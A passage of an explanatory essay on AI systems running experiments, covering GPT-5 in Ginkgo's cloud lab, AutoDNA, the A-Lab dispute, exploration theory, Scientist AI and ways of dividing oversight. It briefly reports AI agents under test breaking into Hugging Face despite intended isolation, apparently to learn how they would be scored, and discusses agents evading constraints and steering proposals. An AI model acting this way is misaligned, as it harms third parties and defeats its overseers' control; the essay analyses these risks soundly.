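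It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. A litre of the new mixture costs about 23% less than a litre of the Stanford one and produces 27% more protein. Cell extract and DNA account for over 90% of the Stanford recipe's cost. GPT-5 seems not to have chosen the amount of either, because the standard procedure fixed both for every reaction, at lower levels than in the Stanford recipe. By the paper's figures, a litre became about $390 cheaper, but the other ingredients account for only about $65 of that. GPT-5 still had to find a combination of the other ingredients that produced more protein from less extract.

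Smith and colleagues also took the yield of the Stanford recipe from the earlier paper. They had used a different preparation of cell extract, which might explain some of the increase in yield. They could find out by testing both recipes with the same extract.

The results improved sharply in the fourth round. Just before that round, Ginkgo's staff had changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. OpenAI and Ginkgo had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the Stanford paper. Making all these changes at once was sensible for people who wanted cheap protein, but it means nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

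### Why did the recipes work?

Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain what it had learned. One of its observations was about spermidine, a cheap chemical that may help stabilise the machinery that makes proteins. In the final round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without it.

Every recipe was an intervention, but this comparison is still observational. GPT-5 chose which recipes would include spermidine, just as the doctors in the drug example chose who got the drug. If it usually added spermidine to recipes that were already good, those recipes would have had higher yields even if spermidine did nothing. The cheapest recipe per gram doesn't contain spermidine. To find out what spermidine does, the team could make several recipes with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

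The researchers say that GPT-5's explanations are plausible but need further experiments. They are right to be cautious, but the project didn't need the explanations to succeed. They measured the yields of thousands of mixtures that nobody had tried in this setting. GPT-5 couldn't have found those yields by reading, although it could find some of the ideas that way. For example, it suggested several of the Stanford recipe's important ingredients before anyone gave it the Stanford paper.

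How well a recipe works also depends on the container and the protein. The robots searched for recipes in plates with tiny wells, where little oxygen reaches the mixture. Staff retested promising recipes by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, which is where the $422 figure comes from. The best recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the wells. When the team used another of the top recipes to make twelve other proteins, they could detect nine, and only six had high enough yields to show up on a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the use of one protein and one production system as a limitation.

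### How text becomes physical action

Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston is a cloud lab, an automated laboratory that people or programs operate remotely. Each instrument sits on a cart with a robotic arm that loads the instrument, and a track carries plates between the carts. GPT-5 controlled the arms only indirectly. It wrote a file listing the volume of each ingredient for every well, and Ginkgo's software turned the file into commands for the machines.

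Before a plate could run, another program checked the file to make sure the laboratory had the ingredients, the volumes were allowed and the plate included the right controls. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. OpenAI says the check prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but can't be carried out by the robots.

A design can pass these checks and still be useless. In one case, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and the robots filled a whole plate with mixtures whose only variable ingredients were glucose and ribose, which made no protein. In another, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. The researchers found only these two seriously flawed designs among the 480 plates, and changed the checks to prevent the second mistake from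 recurring.

Checking whether a plan is worthwhile is harder than checking whether it can run. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and the team couldn't establish that the scores helped.

The machines also need people who know them well. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often gave very different yields. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and replaced others that were forming solids. The typical variation between copies, which had exceeded 40% of the average in some early plates, then fell to 17%. Staff also wrote all the procedures for operating the instruments. When the laboratory was busy, some plates sat for up to 30 hours instead of 20, which could affect comparisons between recipes,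 so from the fourth round the team gave GPT-5 the actual times.

Connecting an AI system to a new instrument can take a lot of work because machines from different manufacturers use different commands. Without a common standard, linking five AI systems to 20 instruments requires 100 separate connections. With a standard, each system and each instrument needs only one connection, for a total of 25.

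### Carrying out known procedures

A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gives AI agents more of this work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the laboratory "AI-native" in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and the team published a paper about the system, AutoDNA, in *Nature* in November 2026. A person types a request, and the agents look up the literature, choose materials, plan the steps, write code for the instruments, analyse the results and adjust the plan.

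The team gave each instrument a description in ordinary language and a standard way for code to control it. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, these describe to the AI model what the instrument can do and how to use it. The agents can then combine instruments without needing the details of each one. Another part of the system checks the code, keeps track of the machines and schedules their work. This setup is more flexible than Ginkgo's, in which GPT-5 could only fill in recipes, but it also gives the AI more opportunities to make mistakes.

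Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) describes four tests from the *Nature* paper:

- AutoDNA made DNA with enzymes and matched the yields that experts had achieved.
- It ran several procedures together 3.2 times faster.
- It stored digital data in DNA and recovered them exactly.
- It found a cancer mutation, KRAS G13D, that clinicians had already detected.

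The data storage test is particularly impressive as engineering. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that it took 11,382 instrument operations. If each operation had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the experiment, the sequence would succeed only about a third of the time. A system may be able to recover from some mistakes, but the machines have to be very reliable. People still supplied the materials and maintained the equipment.

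Most of these tests had known answers, so the researchers would have known something had gone wrong if AutoDNA had returned the wrong message or missed the mutation. The tests provided new evidence that the system can carry out long procedures, but little new knowledge about DNA or cancer. Researchers might later use the same machines to test competing explanations of how a mutation causes disease, but a person or an AI system would first have to design an experiment that could distinguish between them.

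### The A-Lab's disputed materials

An automated laboratory can also carry out an experiment successfully but misinterpret the result. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes solid materials by mixing and heating powders. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described these 41 as new materials.

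To identify a product, the A-Lab shone X-rays at it and compared the resulting pattern with those that possible structures would produce. But two structures can have similar patterns. In a crystal with two metals, for example, the atoms may alternate in a regular order or share the same positions at random. The ordered version's pattern often differs only by a few weak peaks, which are easy to miss.

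In 2024 the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues argued that about two thirds of the claimed materials were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the journal later published a correction.

The robots may have mixed and heated everything correctly. The dispute was about what the X-ray patterns showed, and repeating the same measurement might not have settled it. The researchers needed a measurement that would give clearly different results for ordered and disordered structures. Scientists can misinterpret results even though, as King says, "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive them.

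An AI judge may not solve this problem. Ding and colleagues note that the developers of ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Newer models may do better, but they would still need data that distinguish the possible structures. Ding and colleagues argue that laboratory tests provide stronger checks than a software-only system does. The A-Lab's experience suggests that this depends on whether the measurement can expose the mistake.

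The A-Lab still runs through the night, and Sisson reports that it works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a sample spills or a rack jams, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and look through the cameras. A misread X-ray pattern doesn't stop the machines, so people have to check for such mistakes themselves.

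## Side effects, and who should carry out the experiment

When the A-Lab's researchers misread their X-ray patterns, the journal could print a correction, but nobody could unmix the powders. That hardly mattered. Other experiments change things people care about more, and the published results may not mention those changes.

Suppose the mayor goes ahead with her trial of 200 people. Besides producing a table of results, she will affect:

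- The people in the trial. She has to stop half of them exercising, but a few weeks of this may also give somebody a bad back, which won't get better on the day the trial ends.
- Her supplies. Trials use up money and staff time, and laboratory experiments often use up the thing they study. The Chalmers robots had to kill their yeast to measure what was inside it, and the potter can't unfire a lump of clay.
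- Her surroundings. An experiment may leave behind dirty plates, waste methanol or files on a disk.
- People outside the trial. If 100 residents start exercising in the same week, the regulars at the gym will have to queue.
- Her own access and resources. To run the trial she needs residents' addresses and health records, a budget, and some authority over how people spend their evenings.

Access is easy to overlook because the mayor gets it before the experiment starts. If she cancelled the trial, she would still have the health records and could use them for many other purposes. An AI system preparing an experiment may likewise acquire passwords, computing time or control of an instrument. Nobody has been harmed at that stage, so whoever lends these things has to decide in advance when to take them back.

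### Does the aim of learning make an act safer?

If a door has an alarm, someone who presses on it just to find out whether it is locked will set off the alarm, as would someone trying to get in, even though the person checking the lock seems less of a threat.

The aim does make some difference. A person who only wants to know whether the door is locked can stop once she has found out, and people who want to learn about something often have a reason not to disturb it, as Fossey did with the gorillas she studied. But learning can also require more damage than ordinary use. An engineer who wants a bridge to carry lorries keeps them below its weight limit, but finding out what weight would break such a bridge may require breaking one.

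The aim can also be hard to identify. Kirsh and Maglio separated epistemic actions from pragmatic ones by their main function, and critics object that a single act often has both functions. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, a blog post about simulated agents, illustrates this with small mazes. In one, the agent starts between two possible goals. Reaching the right one earns 1 point, reaching the wrong one loses 10, and a sign at the far end of the maze shows which is which. An agent that guesses scores −4.5 on average, while one that goes to the sign first is sure to score 1. Walking to the sign takes the agent away from both goals, so it is useful only for what the agent learns. In another maze, the goal is in one of three corners and the agent can recognise it only by going there, so each trip is both a search for the goal and an attempt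 to reach it.

The post concludes that epistemic and pragmatic value are separate dimensions, so an act can have a lot of both. An act's epistemic value is how well the agent can expect to do if it sees what happens from then on, minus how well it could do if it saw nothing.

Neth and Müller (2008), in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking*, propose sorting actions by their place in a plan instead. A student in a Tetris experiment might press a key to rotate a piece, rotate it to recognise its shape, recognise the shape to get a high score, and get a high score to earn course credit. Neth and Müller call an action practical if it succeeds by changing the world, and theoretical if it succeeds by changing the agent's own mental state. Once we pick a goal, an action is focal if it achieves that goal and ancillary if it is a means to it. They define an epistemic action as a practical action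 that serves a theoretical one and that the agent could have replaced with thinking. Pressing the key counts because the student could have rotated the piece in her head.

By this definition, most experiments aren't epistemic actions. The lodger couldn't have worked out just by thinking which switch was connected to the lamp. Kirsh and Maglio's looser definition, which includes scouting for a campsite, seems more useful for discussing experiments.

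Still, it helps to ask what each step in a plan is for, and what purpose that serves in turn. Reading a stolen file is a way to learn what is in it, and may also be a step towards blackmail. But Neth and Müller say that the choice of goal is a tool of analysis, not a matter of correctness. This would be awkward for a rule that let AI systems perform epistemic actions freely, because whether the theft was allowed would depend on which goal someone chose to consider.

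Perhaps onlookers can see the difference between trying to learn something and trying to do something. In *Learning looks different from doing*, people watched videos of others shaking a closed box, either to learn something about its contents, such as how many objects it held, or to do something to them, such as shuffling them. The viewers could tell the two aims apart, whether or not they knew the possible tasks beforehand. When they mislabelled a video, they tended to confuse one learning task with another, or one doing task with another. They could also distinguish the two aims when they described the videos in their own words.

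Observers can infer a lot from how someone shakes a box. But the people in the videos had no reason to hide what they were doing, and an AI system's commands to a robot may not reveal its purpose as clearly. Even an observer who correctly guesses the purpose may not know whether the box contains something that shaking could break, such as eggs.

### Agents designed to seek knowledge

Theorists have studied the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to learn. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that starts with a list of possible worlds, each with a probability, and chooses actions to gain as much information as it can about which world it is in. The mayor chooses experiments by their expected information gain in much the same way, but the agent's list can include every world whose probabilities a computer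 could calculate.

Orseau explained the appeal of knowledge-seeking agents in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). An agent that seeks rewards may take control of the signal that delivers them, as rats did when scientists let them stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent can't fake knowledge in this way, because it would already know any information it had planted for itself. It also doesn't have to choose between exploring and using what it knows, since exploring is its whole purpose.

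An earlier version of the agent could treat noise as information, so it might watch an untuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) attributes this to the agent maximising entropy rather than information about the world. Each toss of a coin that you know to be fair carries 1 bit of entropy but tells you nothing new about the coin, so an agent that seeks entropy will keep tossing it. Orseau and colleagues prove that their 2013 agent doesn't count noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

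Avoiding traps is a limited form of caution, because it protects only the agent's own ability to learn. Suppose an agent can learn 10 bits by ordinary means. A risky experiment would give it 2 more, but has a one in ten chance of cutting it off from all further learning before it gets them. The agent can expect 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 bits if it does the risky experiment first, and 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 bits if it does it last. A patient agent will therefore do the risky experiment last.

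Now suppose the one in ten chance is of poisoning a village's water supply, and the agent will get its 2 bits whether or not that happens. It can expect 12 bits in any order, so its goal gives it no reason to wait. It would avoid the risk only if it expected the villagers' deaths to reduce how much it could learn.

No company sells an agent like this, but real AI systems have also done damage while trying to find something out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research investigated. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score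 them, which is a partly epistemic aim.

### The price of trying everything

An agent that seeks rewards also has to explore, because it may not know where the best ones are. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask what happens if the agent must explore enough to be sure of doing well in the end.

At each step, their agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually gets as close as you like to the best achievable from its current situation. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. The standard is lenient in one way, because it ignores past mistakes. An agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as possible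 from there.

But the demand covers an enormous range of worlds. Suppose the agent presses a red button five times, gets nothing, and never presses it again. In some possible world, everything so far would have looked the same, but a sixth press would have brought the highest reward forever. The agent can't rule that world out, and if it is in that world, it will always fall short of the best it could do. So it has to press a sixth time. The same reasoning applies to every later press, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything it keeps getting a chance to try.

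If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. In the long run it is certain to destroy itself unless such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, because an agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities to reach that point. For instance, a person who can hold a pen can hurt himself with it.

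The theorem applies to any event, such as a fire that burns down the laboratory, and not only to the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses its recurring opportunities to cause it.

The proof assumes that in the agent's actual world, no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. If there were such a course of action, the agent could find it and stop exploring. The assumption seems safe for the real world, though Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would try everything even without it. One of these is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq seeks rewards, but is more likely to switch to exploring when it expects to learn more.

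The guarantee itself is easier to question. In a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that he knew the laws of physics wouldn't change tomorrow, so he could do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that the reader was only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainties leave people with the same choice between giving up some knowledge and risking destruction. For example, one of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tested it. But the reader has a point, since nobody needs a machine that prepares for every world a computer could describe.

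An agent can explore less if it gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent with two levers. One always gives half a point, and the other gives nothing until some unknown date and a full point afterwards. The agent thinks there is a one in two chance that the date will never come and a one in four chance that it has already passed. It also values each point 10% less for each step of delay. Trying the uncertain lever once at the start raises its average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries that lever on step 100 and gets nothing, it should think the chance that the date will never come is 102 in 103. It then stops trying the lever, because one more try would lower its average to 0.46 at best.

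This agent may never find a lever that was worth pulling. It may also be unsafe, because how much it explores depends on its initial probabilities. If it started out confident that the red button was harmless, it would press the button.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor, perhaps a person, and watch what happens. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of it handing over control falls towards zero. In a simple simulation where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee had a weak mentor but still did better than both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but it must be trustworthy because it does the exploring. In the forum discussion,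 Cohen advised leaving exploration to a person or some trusted entity.

### Somebody has to intervene

It is tempting to reason that if a question can only be answered by intervening, an AI system that answers it has to intervene. The mayor's question shows what is wrong with this. To find out whether exercise affects sleep, somebody has to change who exercises, or must have done so already in a town like hers. But it doesn't have to be the AI system she asks. The system could reply:

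Researchers can randomise exercise among 200 people. If the exercisers sleep better, exercise affects sleep. If they sleep about the same, the researchers can randomise sleep to find out whether sleep affects exercise.

This is an adaptive design in three sentences. It covers what to do and what to conclude for each possible result, so the mayor's staff can run the experiment themselves. For finding the source of the influence among the 100 variables in a row, the plan could be a single rule: keep randomising the variable in the middle of the remaining stretch until you find the source.

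Plans like this can't cover every surprise. If the mayor tells people not to exercise and half of them go running anyway, she will have to go back and ask what to do. Some plans would also be too long to write out in advance. GPT-5 couldn't have planned all 29,527 of its protein recipes at the start, because the later ones depended on earlier results. But it still only had to write the recipes, which Ginkgo's laboratory then made.

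A better reason for letting a system intervene is speed. *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (van Lier, 2023) gives the example of quantum computers, whose parts lose their delicate states when disturbed. Researchers have designed AI systems to detect and correct these errors while an experiment is running, which no person could do quickly enough. When van Lier wrote, the systems had worked only in simulations.

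Van Lier uses the example to distinguish passive from active roles in research. She starts from Beisbart's view that an experimenter has to intervene and observe. A microscope or a robot arm is passive because it only helps a scientist do these things, while a system is active if it can do both by itself. She thinks the AI in a self-driving laboratory meets the condition for observing at most, because it plans the experiments but doesn't take part in them. This may understate the AI's role. If robots carry out whatever the AI plans and nobody checks the plans, it makes little difference to people nearby that the AI doesn't perform the experiments itself.

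### Scientist AI

The best-known proposal for a system that doesn't carry out its own experiments is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes it as a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own in the world. (Sakana's AI Scientist, despite the similar name, runs its own experiments.) Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI could do scientific research even when the research involves experiments.

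In the mayor's example, Scientist AI starts with a probability for each theory, say one third each for models A, B and C. It uses these to generate experiments that are likely to be informative, such as randomising exercise. It can then suppose that one theory is true and somebody performs the experiment, and generate a possible result. Under model A, for example, 81 of the 100 exercisers might sleep well. If the typical results differ a lot from theory to theory, the experiment is worth doing. After somebody has done it, the system updates its probabilities and the cycle starts again. Before the experiment, the system only answers questions about what is likely.

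Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to support their claim that science doesn't always need agents. AlphaFold doesn't do experiments, but it learned from shapes that people had measured over several decades. It is a good example of dividing the work between people who run experiments and a program that makes predictions, but the experiments were still necessary.

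The system might propose a dangerous or unethical experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before anyone sees a proposal, the system would estimate how likely the experiment is to cause harm and reject it if the risk is too high.

The guardrail should catch experiments whose dangers are already known. This is harder when the experiment tests whether something is dangerous. Suppose the system assigns 90% probability to the theory that a new drug is harmless and 10% to the theory that it kills one patient in five. If 100 people take it, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 2. The guardrail can report this estimate, but can't make it more certain without more evidence. An experiment is most informative when the theories predict different results, so if the result is whether people die, the system will be unsure how much harm the most informative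 experiments would do.

The guardrail's decisions also depend on what it counts as one experiment. Suppose it rejects anything with more than a 5% chance of killing somebody. It would reject the trial of 100 people, but it would let one patient take the drug, because the chance of a death is only 2%. If the patient survives, the drug looks slightly safer, so the guardrail would let a second patient take it, and then a third. It could approve 20 patients in a row this way, even though it would have rejected a single plan to treat all 20, because the chance that one of them would die was nearly 10% at the start. Giving the drug to one patient at a time is still far better than giving it to 100 at once, since the doctors can stop after the first death.

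In June 2025 Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit set up to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper mostly proposes a research programme rather than describing a finished system, so it doesn't settle how well the idea would work.

Even if people are told to use a system only for advice, it may still have goals, because its goals depend partly on how its developers trained it. If they rewarded it whenever people followed its proposals and got an exciting result, it could learn to make proposals that people were likely to follow. Rewarding it for accurate predictions seems safer, as long as its predictions don't affect what happens.

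### Four ways to divide the work

There are several possibilities between a system that only gives advice and one that runs a laboratory alone. We can compare them using the example of the 100 variables in a row. An investigator can find the source with at most six experiments run one after another, or with 50 run at once. Suppose each experiment takes a day, the laboratory can run any number at the same time, and a review takes a week.

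| Arrangement | What people approve | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | Each plan, which they then carry out themselves | Up to 6 | Up to 48 |
| Approval of each experiment | Each plan, before the system runs it | Up to 6 | Up to 48 |
| Fixed list | The whole list, once | 50 | 8 |
| Free action in a bounded laboratory | The limits of the laboratory, once | Up to 6 | Up to 13 |

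The first two arrangements in this example are slow because people review the plans six times, not because people do the work. If the system proposed the rule about the middle variable, people could review it once, carry it out themselves and finish in 13 days. They would have to approve all 63 experiments that the rule might call for, even though it would never call for more than six. If each review took an hour instead of a week, all the arrangements except the fixed list would take similar amounts of time.

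The fixed list is quick but has more side effects than the sequence. If the variables are genes and each experiment uses ten mice, the list uses 500 mice and the sequence at most 60. But reviewers can see the whole list before any experiment starts, so they may notice that two steps are harmless separately but not together, like using bleach and an ammonia cleaner in the same bathroom. Someone who approves one step on Monday and the other on Thursday could easily miss this.

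Approving each experiment protects people only if the reviewers understand what they are approving. Reviewing each of GPT-5's recipes for five minutes would have taken about 2,460 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Only about one plate in 240 was seriously flawed, and people who rarely find anything wrong tend to stop looking carefully.

Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the agent act and have a mentor veto dangerous actions, if she can recognise them as they come up. But they point out that she may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated and unfamiliar for her to think of. If the agent proposes one, she may not see the danger. This is a reason to have people choose the experiments themselves, or to favour plans they could have come up with, though that means giving up some unfamiliar experiments that might have been the most valuable.

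In a bounded laboratory, people don't have to understand every experiment. They decide what the system can reach and how much damage it could do with that, and then let it work. A good boundary deliberately limits the system's abilities so that nothing it can try would be a disaster. This approach suits the Chalmers yeast, which robots can regrow from frozen stock. It resembles a method that Cohen and colleagues mention in their review of safe exploration, in which an agent takes only actions that it can probably undo.

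But the boundary has to hold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that as AI agents get better at seeking information, external constraints will become less effective, and people will have to shape the agents' preferences instead. A system that is better at finding things out is more likely to find a way around its constraints. But their worked example is a simulated maze that an agent completes in two steps, which is a small basis for a claim about governing AI. It also seems unwise to rely on shaping preferences alone, since people can easily be wrong about what an agent prefers.

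Some questions can't be answered in a laboratory that shields people from an experiment's side effects. If a mayor wants to know what makes her residents sleep well, the residents have to be part of the experiment, so containing it won't protect them.

### Screening requests to a cloud lab

A cloud lab receives instructions from people and programs its operators may know little about, so they have to decide which ones to carry out. Ginkgo checked GPT-5's designs automatically, mainly to avoid wasting plates, but allowing only ingredients the lab has in stock also limits the harm a request can do. At Chalmers, where the researchers used their own lab, a person also reviewed each plan for safety.

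Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for longer. Since 2009, members of an industry consortium have checked who is placing each order and compared the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous microbes. A cloud lab can similarly ask who the customer is and what the experiment is for, restrict the organisms and chemicals it stocks, and have a specialist look at anything unusual. When the request comes from an AI system, the lab also needs the name of a responsible person.

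Screening works best against dangers already on a list. A dangerous new combination of permitted ingredients may pass, and a laboratory that carries out only one step of a plan can't judge the rest. Requiring customers to submit the whole plan would help, though some would object to revealing their research.

### Proposals also have effects

Even a system that only writes proposals affects the world, because people act on what it writes. When the mayor thought her three models equally likely, randomising exercise and randomising sleep were each expected to give her 0.92 bits of information. A system that recommended one of them would be deciding whether 200 people had to change their exercise or their sleep. If it favoured sleep trials for some other reason, perhaps because its developers had rewarded it for proposals that impressed sleep researchers, it could recommend them every time. The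 mayor would get just as much information, so she would have no reason to suspect anything.

This is a good objection to the idea that proposals are harmless, but it applies at least as much to a system that runs its own experiments. That system also chooses what to test, and nobody has to agree before it starts. The mayor can refuse a proposal, ask for a cheaper one or show it to a doctor. She can also ask for several plans, with the expected information, cost and risk of each, so that she chooses between them herself. When she sees that the two trials are equally informative but randomising sleep costs £3,000 more, she will probably start with exercise.

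These precautions work only if she uses them. If the mayor's office carries out every proposal on the day it arrives, the system is in effect running the experiments through the staff.
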